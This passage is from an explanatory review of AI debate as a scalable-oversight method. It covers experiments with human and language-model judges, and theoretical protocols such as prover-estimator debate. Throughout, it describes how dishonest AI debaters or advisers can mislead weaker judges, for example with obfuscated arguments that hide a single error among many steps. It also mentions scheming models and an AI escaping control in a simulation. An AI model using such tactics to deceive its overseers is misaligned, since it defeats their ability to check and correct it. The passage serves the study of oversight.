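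Debaters revealed less of the story than advisers did, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%, so the amount of evidence does not explain the result. The choice of evidence might explain it, because a dishonest adviser can leave out the passage that gives the answer away, while an opponent will find it. On this reading, debate worked mainly by retrieving evidence, which would fit the 2022 finding that quotations help.

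The questions suit retrieval fairly well. Readers in the original test thought that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26.1% needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a later test of language models, found that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs. Finding the right paragraph would be valuable if an AI system had read far more than its supervisor could, but it falls far short of checking an argument with a thousand steps.

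This is also why these debates were a weak test for obfuscated arguments, and nobody had asked the debaters to try any. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that harder questions might make such arguments a problem. As a fallback, they suggested that judges report low confidence when a debate became too confusing, or side only with a debater who had positively proved a point. They recognised that this second rule gives up some of the power of the original proposal, in which a judge can trust a claim because the opponent failed to refute it.

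### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Consultancy soon became the standard comparison for debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, uses consultancy and the hidden-passage setting, with language models as debaters.

In the consultancy baseline, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser gets 50%. Real systems are often right much more than half the time. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will do better than the judges in the 2023 debates. Researchers have therefore also tried open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

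In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this more realistic comparison. They gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. They told participants that it was usually but not always correct. Half the participants first had to read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but no more accurate overall, which shows how hard it can be to improve on trusting a system that is usually right. The two sets of arguments were not a full debate, however, since neither side replied to the other.

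The harsher version is also worth keeping. A judge cannot correct a system in training if the judge always believes it, and safety researchers worry about cases in which the system is trying to mislead. A result against consultancy is evidence about those cases, but it is little evidence about whether debate would improve the average answer from an ordinary assistant. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) questions the practice of measuring judges' accuracy. According to Recchia and colleagues, its alternative is to measure how strongly a protocol rewards telling the truth over deceiving, which is closer to what matters in training.

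### Very high reliability or a significant gain

In June 2025, Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving present their protocol for dealing with obfuscated arguments. She admired the theory but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem in practice. She also questioned her own evidence from human experiments, because the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence.

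Irving agreed with her about the theory and also criticized the later experiments. Irving wrote that studies of debate and other oversight methods since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so too little empirical work had looked at it in detail. Irving hoped for more experiments with people, and for question sets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

Barnes replied that she wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding test of success, which was "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability". She objected to the usual alternative, showing that a protocol beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because it takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving had made much the same point to Jacob Pfau a few weeks earlier, saying that the high standard for success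 set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. Irving and Pfau both work on the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) lists them among the people who wrote the team's research agenda.

The 2023 study illustrates her objection. If debate really raises accuracy from 74% to 84%, an experiment needs about 250 sessions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Michael and colleagues had fewer, though the work took nearly a year from the first pilots. Averages can also hide the failure Barnes cares about. If a dishonest debater has a trick that always works but uses it in only one debate in 20, judges' accuracy falls by at most 5 points, which few studies would detect.

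Her standard is much better at exposing a bad protocol, as OpenAI's team did several times, than at confirming a good one. It takes 29 correct verdicts in a row to be 95% confident that judges are wrong less than 10% of the time, and 299 to be equally confident that they are wrong less than 1% of the time. The standard also needs some comparison, because a very well-informed judge might have reached the right answer without a debate. It makes sense to look for tricks first and to measure the benefit of debate only once people have stopped finding them.

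Pfau suggested a type of question that would keep the hidden text but make quotations less decisive. The debaters, but not the judge, see a proof from a textbook and argue about whether the book uses a particular theorem to prove the result. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which approach is more natural. Pfau wanted to know how often debaters can find sturdy arguments for such judgements.

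UK AISI has since offered to fund such work. In its call for research, it asks for studies of how to design human debate experiments, including small trials to improve later ones, and cites the flaws that OpenAI's team found. It also asks for a set of questions on which a dishonest debater could succeed with obfuscated arguments.

Later human studies have mostly tested whether debate can overcome what people already believe. The 2023 study could not test this because its judges began with no opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate led human judges and several kinds of model judge to more accurate judgements of disputed factual claims than consultancy did.

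In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments, with 507 people. They dropped the hidden text and used claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

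Debate moved people towards the truth here without any privileged text to quote from, so the benefit is harder to explain as retrieval from a hidden passage. The gain was significant, but the judges started below 50% accuracy and finished less than 8 points above 50%. When Carro and colleagues pooled these judgements with those of people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, and kept only the judgements made with at least 85% confidence, accuracy after the debate was 75%. The debates were short, with three turns of at most 100 words per side and no questions from the judge. Barnes thought such brief exchanges would reveal little about obfuscated arguments.

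## Language models as debaters and judges, 2024 to 2026

Debates between people are slow to collect, and GPT-4 had been a poor debater when Michael and colleagues tried it in 2023. By early 2024 other researchers had models that argued well enough to study. They could run thousands of debates, vary the debaters' skill and use weaker models as judges. They told existing models to debate, without yet training them on the verdicts, and counted how often the judge chose the right answer. This tests whether debate helps a judge, but not whether it makes a model honest.

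### Making the debaters more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the hidden-passage setting. Two copies of a model debated a question about a science fiction story over three rounds, with each argument limited to 150 words. Software marked the genuine quotations, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. In the consultancy condition, the adviser could use twice as many words per round. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, played the debaters, the adviser and the model judge.

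| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The researchers selected 21 human judges for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions, and the 89% figure comes from readers in the original reading test. With debate, people who had never seen the story did about as well as those readers.

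Khan and colleagues used two methods to make the debaters more persuasive without changing the model itself. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes several versions of a speech, and another model, which cannot see the story, estimates how likely each one is to win over a judge. The debater uses the top version. The main results used 16 versions. In critique and refinement, a model writes several criticisms of a draft, and the debater rewrites the draft in response to the most helpful one. Best-of-N worked better. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the team had got the models to debate well enough for results to start appearing.

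Khan and colleagues tested how persuasiveness affected the verdicts by holding a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths. They rated the debaters with Elo, the chess rating system, in which every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When two copies of the same debater faced each other, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a high rating. But more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate, because persuasiveness helped wrong advisers more than right ones.

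Supporters of debate had hoped for this pattern, but there were only hints of it in the 2023 study. However, the comparison made debate look better than it was. Michael pointed out in a talk about this research that the model judge believed the adviser around 90% of the time, which means that much of the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy came from the judge's gullibility. The gap was 10 points for human judges. The models' training also favoured honesty, so they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although Khan and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the instructions and using the most plausible wrong answers.

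The experiment also helped answer whether judges need the arguments at all, a question the human debates had left open. The model judge was most accurate when GPT-4-Turbo debaters could only quote from the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue, since a dishonest debater could then invent a different story. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. In two thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

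Letting human judges ask questions did not raise their accuracy. This was surprising because silent judges in earlier debates had misunderstood things that nobody corrected. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and extra rounds did not help. Debate therefore seems to have worked in this setting mainly by showing judges the right passage.

### When nothing is hidden

A supervisor of a superhuman system will often have all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out the answer. Khan and colleagues tested a setup closer to this before settling on hidden passages. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than simpler uses of the same model on nine of ten question sets. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. The researchers suspected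 that weaker models were too poor at weighing arguments, and noted that a judge who has all the information can ignore the debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind investigated this much more thoroughly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to language models. In three tasks, they hid a text from the judge. In five others, they hid nothing, and the questions covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. In the last task, everyone could see the same images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the adviser, and the researchers compared four judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

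Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend an answer chosen at random. On tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than when answering alone, but all of them did better still when they could read the text. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden, the comparison between debate and judges answering alone gave mixed results.

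| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges here because they were weaker than the debaters but still somewhat capable. Even for them the benefit was small or absent, and one result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues thought the judges might be at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them to answer questions but probably not to assess debates. They suggested training judges for that task.

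Their review of 24 mistaken verdicts partly supports this explanation. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, made its own logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the dishonest argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, where half the mistakes involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

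### Who chooses the side

Both studies assigned the adviser a random answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, where the adviser defends the answer it chooses, and open debate, where one debater chooses an answer and its opponent defends the other. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer to defend on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

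Judges were at least as accurate in open consultancy as in open debate, but they made different mistakes. In open consultancy, they tended to believe the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at noticing when the first debater had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat worse at accepting right answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects can cancel. Suppose a debater chooses correctly 84% of the time. Adding an opponent raises the judge's accuracy by 30 points when that debater is wrong and lowers it by 6 points when that debater is right. Across 100 questions, the judge gains about 4.8 correct verdicts and loses about 5.0. Overall accuracy is almost unchanged, but the judge catches many more errors. Kenton and colleagues thought catching errors probably mattered most in training.

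For this comparison, the researchers reused the existing debates and treated the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own as the one that had chosen its answer. Its opponent therefore had to disagree even when that answer was right, which may explain why judges rejected some correct answers. They suggested trying a version in which both debaters could choose their answers and could defend the same one.

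In *Open consultancy* (2024), the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed letting the AI adviser choose which answer to argue for. Roger argued that this could work even if the AI might be scheming against its users, as long as it was trained to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. People would then trust the trained adviser, Roger explained in a comment on the forum post *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Roger most wanted to know whether a model trained to convince a judge would do best by arguing for what it believed. Researchers cannot find this out by prompting models trained for other purposes.

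The choice between random and chosen sides also affects how to interpret a 2025 study with human judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged the truth of claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. They then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, who could cite scientific sources, and judged the claim again. The study ran 448 sessions of each kind.

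| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though the difference was not statistically significant among sceptical judges. Debate helped sceptical and mainstream judges by about the same amount. Most of the difference between the two groups came from mainstream judges whom an adviser had talked out of a correct answer. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they ended up right only 39.5% of the time.

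The adviser argued for a random side, which strongly affects how it compares with debate. Across both groups, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% with an incorrect one. If judges treated every adviser the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have left them more accurate than debate did.

Rahman and colleagues also tested language models as judges. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debate, about the same as the human judges. When the researchers gave it individual participants' backgrounds and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. However, it agreed with the people it was imitating on only 66% of debates, slightly less often than without their profiles, so such judges are poor stand-ins for particular people even if they are more accurate.

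### Abler judges and abler debaters

For debate to remain useful, judges have to stay accurate as debaters become more capable. In the nine-task study, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study. When judges could see all the information the debaters had, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness, and judges' accuracy also changed little.

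In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined how models' debating and judging skills change with general ability. They paired 13 models as debaters and judges on 20 questions from each of four datasets, then gave each model separate ratings for debating and judging. Their measure of general ability was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

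On three of the datasets, judge ratings rose with a model's general ability, while debater ratings stayed about the same. On the fourth, BoolQ, neither rating changed much. The flat debater ratings make sense because a more capable model argues better for both the truth and the lie, and the two improvements roughly cancel. Engels and colleagues found this result promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

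They also estimated how well oversight would work when the supervised model was 400 points above its overseer in general ability. Overseers could work in a chain, each checking a somewhat stronger model, if that improved the odds. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for three other games, in which models had to find a hidden enemy, spot sabotaged code or stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation. Debate's rate was the highest of the four, as Elasky and colleagues later pointed out, but a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The debate estimate therefore implies almost no useful oversight at that gap.

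The forecast is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart. With 20 questions, a single judge's accuracy against a single debater has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. The general trend for judges is more believable than the forecast because it combines many pairings.

### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested the version in which nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. They also used tasks where the judge could see everything, which had given the weakest results in 2024. A debate went like this:

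1. The proposer solves a problem.
2. The critic examines the solution and decides whether it agrees.
3. Both make an opening argument at the same time, and then both make a rebuttal.
4. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and all the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct.

The comparison was open consultancy, with the proposer as the adviser. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Software tests or a stored answer determined whether each solution was right, so the researchers could check every verdict.

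They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for two categories, "correct" and "incorrect". A category's precision is the share of the judge's verdicts in that category that are right, and its recall is the share of solutions belonging to the category that the judge puts there. Its F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. The measure therefore penalises judges that approve everything, as judges in consultancy tend to do.

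The table gives the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy, in points out of 100, and the share of problems each model could solve alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
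| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because consultancy then worked better. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the safer estimate, so they describe the gains as 7 to 16 points. They did not repeat the puzzle debates with the simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink too.

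Macro-F1 can exaggerate the benefit of debate. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses by tossing a coin scores about 0.50, while one that guesses "correct" 90% of the time scores about 0.40, though neither can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A protocol could therefore raise the score just by making judges approve fewer solutions. For the three pairs that improved, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed roughly the same. Judges that had only become stricter would have rejected more correct solutions too. The critic was giving these judges real information, such as an input that made a program fail or an example grid that broke the proposed rule.

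This kind of improvement is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards faulty reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The benefit does not seem to come from more text or computation, at least for code, because adding a second adviser to consultancy did not close its gap with debate.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check instead of just summarising what each side said.

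To test the condition about accuracy, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairs where debate helped. In the two pairs where debate failed, it scored slightly lower than the judge (the gpt-oss pair) or only 0.7 points higher (the smaller Qwen pair). Debate therefore helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at checking solutions. It was not enough for the debaters to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because this was true in all the pairs, including the two where debate failed. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of problems but classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

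For the condition about checking, the researchers reviewed judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had verified the solution itself. For code, they reviewed samples of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | One adviser | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
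| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

In the two pairs where debate failed, adding a critic made the judge check less. These judges treated the two sides as witnesses and reported what each had said. A critic can therefore do harm if it leads a judge to do less of its own checking, although these judges' overall scores barely changed.

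In the three successful pairs, the weaker judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the better critic's, which is what a developer would want. But the judges mostly did not become more accurate than the critics, even though a judge that checks every claim might be expected to catch some of the critic's mistakes. A developer could have got about the same accuracy by using the critic's opinion alone. The reason to have a judge is that the critic might be wrong or dishonest, but nobody had given these critics a reason to mislead.

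### Why rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairs where debate helped, this did not significantly change macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. They suggest a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and a judge decides.

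This fits the earlier results. Model judges in the hidden-passage debates did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Three studies with different tasks and models have therefore found little benefit from longer debates, even though the proposal's theoretical power comes from adding turns.

In the 2018 proposal, each turn narrows the dispute until the judge can decide a single small claim. In these studies, however, the debaters used the extra turns to keep arguing about the whole question, and the judge read everything. A second speech about the same solution may well add little when the first has already identified the bug. Elasky and colleagues also point out that rebuttals might be useful in training even if they do not change verdicts, a benefit their experiment could not detect.

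### How much five pairs can explain

The two conditions help explain many of the earlier results. In the hidden-passage setting, the debaters have a large advantage over the judge, and their quotations are easy to check. Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from judging debates between copies of itself, which is expected if the debaters were no better than the judge at recognising right answers. Gemma 7B was much weaker than the debaters but may have been unable to use what they told it. In the logic puzzles where a judge ignored a correct criticism, the judge seems to have failed to check it.

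However, this explanation is easy to fit to old results. One can attribute a failure with a strong judge to the critic having no advantage, and a failure with a weak judge to the judge not checking. Elasky and colleagues do not claim to have reconciled the earlier findings, and they warn that their test does not transfer neatly to debates where both sides have assigned positions. A better test would be to measure the critic's advantage and the judge's habits on new pairs of models, and predict which pairs will benefit before running the debates.

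Five pairs is also a very small sample. Three benefited and two did not, so an irrelevant characteristic would have a one in ten chance of ranking all three successes above both failures. Elasky and colleagues considered several characteristics before settling on these two, which makes a lucky match more likely. The same pairs failed to meet both conditions, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, and they included both pairs that worked on puzzles, so general ability or the type of task might explain part of the result. The researchers acknowledge most of this and call their account a hypothesis. It is still practical, because a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

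None of these studies was designed to produce obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues write that the problem does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theoretical work on it assumes a different structure of argument and rebuttal. That difference is not very reassuring, since Barnes and Christiano had found that dishonest debaters could use the tactic in ordinary free text. A better reason to think the problem may not apply is that the critic can usually point to a specific counterexample in their tasks. A wrong program fails on some input, and a wrong rule usually conflicts with one of the example grids.

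A critic facing an obfuscated argument could still meet the accuracy condition, because it may know that the conclusion is false even when the judge does not. But it could not give the judge a specific claim to check.

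## Protocols redesigned against hidden errors, 2023 to 2026

During those experiments, theorists looked for rules to help a critic who knows a conclusion is false but cannot say why. They first found a protocol in which an honest critic can always locate the error, provided the proposer writes out the whole argument. That condition excludes many of the questions debate was meant for, so in 2025 they tried rules under which nobody has to locate the error.

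### One judgement for any number of steps

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a harder standard called doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge must do far less work than the honest debater.

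The redesigned protocols treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers a question in one step without revealing how. Complexity theorists already had methods for checking a single prover by questioning it, but those methods need a mathematical definition of every step, so they fail when a computation consults an oracle. The protocols avoid this limitation by having two debaters compete.

Suppose a person could verify an answer by working through T steps, some of which call for judgement.

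1. The proposer writes out all T steps, predicting what a person would say wherever a step needs human judgement.
2. The critic points to a step it believes is wrong, or accepts the argument.
3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

The honest side needs roughly T log T steps of computation, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, more than the legislators who passed them realised. A rater would have to read such a law very closely to notice the key phrase, but an equally skilled critic could point straight to it.

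A 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculates how much the judge has to read in a similar protocol. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate the critic disputes and three give the gate's output and its two inputs. However, the debaters in this result have unlimited computation, so the critic always knows which gate is wrong.

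Human judgement is also noisy. In an example from the 2023 paper, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn that leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws. Raters may disagree about whether a study has such a flaw, so the proposer gives the probability that a rater would find one, such as 75%. If the critic objects, a sample of raters judges the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

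If the critic does not object, the debaters draw a definite answer at random with the stated probability so that the debate can continue. Each gets a random number from a fresh copy of the other, and they combine the two numbers so that neither debater controls the result. This stops a dishonest debater from choosing the outcomes of random steps, which Irving and colleagues had noted as a problem in 2018.

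If every probability is off by 1/T, no single one looks wrong, but together the errors may still change the answer. The theorem therefore depends on a number K, which limits this effect. If each judgement's probability is off by at most some small amount, the final probability is off by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K<sup>2</sup>. For a fragile argument, K can be about as large as T, and then checking every step would take less work. Even when K is 1, the published protocol takes around 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, but neither version gives a practical protocol.

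The more basic limitation is that the proposer has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. The same limit led Barnes and Christiano to lower their expectations in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged it and asked whether another model could handle longer arguments while still giving the honest side an efficient way to win.

### How recursion brings the problem back

A trained model may need far fewer steps to reach an answer than a person needs to check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case in which a language model's answer rests on patterns in its training text, so T is about as large as that whole text and writing out T steps is infeasible. The model has learned much faster shortcuts, but a person cannot judge them.

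To study this case, the 2024 post adds a second oracle that represents what the debaters know. Both oracles can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and others too. Any question the debaters' oracle can answer also has a longer explanation in steps that a person could judge.

This seems to make recursion very efficient. Suppose the proposer writes an argument of 1,000 steps in its own terms, and each step would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The critic disputes one step, the proposer explains only that one, and the critic picks a line of the explanation for the judge to check. The proposer writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. Each extra level of explanation makes the full argument 1,000 times longer but adds only 1,000 steps to the debate.

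A dishonest proposer can exploit steps where the honest answer is "I don't know". It can choose 1,000 steps that neither debater can settle and fill in the answers so that exactly one is wrong. The critic knows that the conclusion is false but not which step to dispute. To be sure of finding the error, it would need explanations of all 1,000 steps, which would bring the total back to a million. This happens in the RSA-2048 example, where neither side can tell which range contains a factor. It cannot happen in the 2023 protocol, because both debaters can judge every step.

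In the model, the problem comes from the way recursion saves work. It passes through claims that are too complicated for the judge, and a dishonest proposer can choose claims that are also too hard for the debaters. The post's remedy, in which the critic tests the proposer on problems with a secret answer, did not work for every kind of problem.

### Estimating the error instead of finding it

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving presented prover-estimator debate. The prover proposes an answer and breaks the argument for it into parts, and the estimator assigns each part a probability of being true. An estimator that suspects an error but cannot find it can express that doubt by giving every part a slightly lower probability.

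The designers corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026 and changed some of the rules. Under the corrected version, a debate about a yes-or-no question runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probable the estimator considers the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
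3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply about the claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
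6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true. The prover again gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from the truth and whether the prover had the direction right.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Differences found later in the debate count for more, so the judge's verdict carries the most weight.

In this example with invented numbers, the claim needs two subclaims and both are true, so the right answer is yes. The debate has one split. The weights are 1/4 for the agreement reward in step 1, 1/2 for the comparison in step 4, and 1 for the judge's check. The table gives an honest prover's average reward against three estimators.

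| | Estimator is truthful | Estimator lies, then tells the truth | Estimator lies throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of each subclaim | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Implied probability that both are true | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Reward for agreement | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward from comparing estimates | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Reward from the judge's check | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
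| Prover's total | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last column, the estimator says that at most one subclaim is false, which makes its figures consistent. But the judge then finds that a subclaim with a stated probability of 70% is true. Either way, the estimator loses 0.15 by lying.

Now suppose the right answer is no and the prover says yes. One of the two subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives "yes" a probability of 0%, so the prover earns nothing for agreement. The estimator then gives each subclaim a 50% chance of being true and says that exactly one is. This is consistent with 0%, so the prover earns nothing from the comparison either. Finally, the prover picks a subclaim and guesses whether 50% is too high or too low. It gains 0.5 half the time and loses 0.5 half the time, averaging zero.

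The same thing happens with 1,024 steps and one hidden error. The estimator gives each step a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the prover picks a step at random and challenges the estimate as too low, it gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 out of 1,024 debates and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. Under the earlier recursive rules, a dishonest debater with this argument would have won 1,023 debates out of 1,024.

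### What the estimator has to know

In the example with two subclaims, a prover who could locate the false subclaim would gain 0.5 every time, twice what an honest prover earns from a truthful estimator. When a commenter on the post asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol assumes the debaters have the same knowledge, as two copies of a model would, especially if the estimator can see the prover's reasoning. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to steer the debate in ways the estimator cannot defend against.

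When the estimator and prover have equal knowledge, the estimator's probabilities can be wrong as long as the prover cannot distinguish them from the truth, on average over many questions. The proof constructs such an estimator by first treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. It then repeatedly finds a pattern of mistakes that the prover could exploit and adjusts the probabilities to remove it. After a limited number of adjustments, no exploitable pattern remains. The estimator needs only a limited amount of extra computation, mostly to query copies of the prover.

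This proves that a good estimator exists but does not provide a way to find one. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which developers do not have, so they have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The upper limit on the estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each split, because it contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for 12. A real estimator might need much less computation, but the guarantee is useful only if each split is small.

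### Why honest arguments have to be stable

So far this covers soundness, meaning that dishonest answers do not win. Completeness, meaning that honest answers can win, is harder. The honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim it uses, and its argument has to be stable, so that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not flip the conclusion.

Suppose an honest prover's answer rests on 12 subclaims, all true and all necessary, and the rewards are the same as in the table. The estimator gives the answer a probability of 0% and claims that exactly one of the 12 subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then gets a probability of 11/12, which is only slightly wrong and is consistent with the 0%. When the judge finds that the chosen subclaim is true, the prover earns only 1/12, or about 0.08. A truthful estimator would have lost 0.25, so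 lying is now the better strategy.

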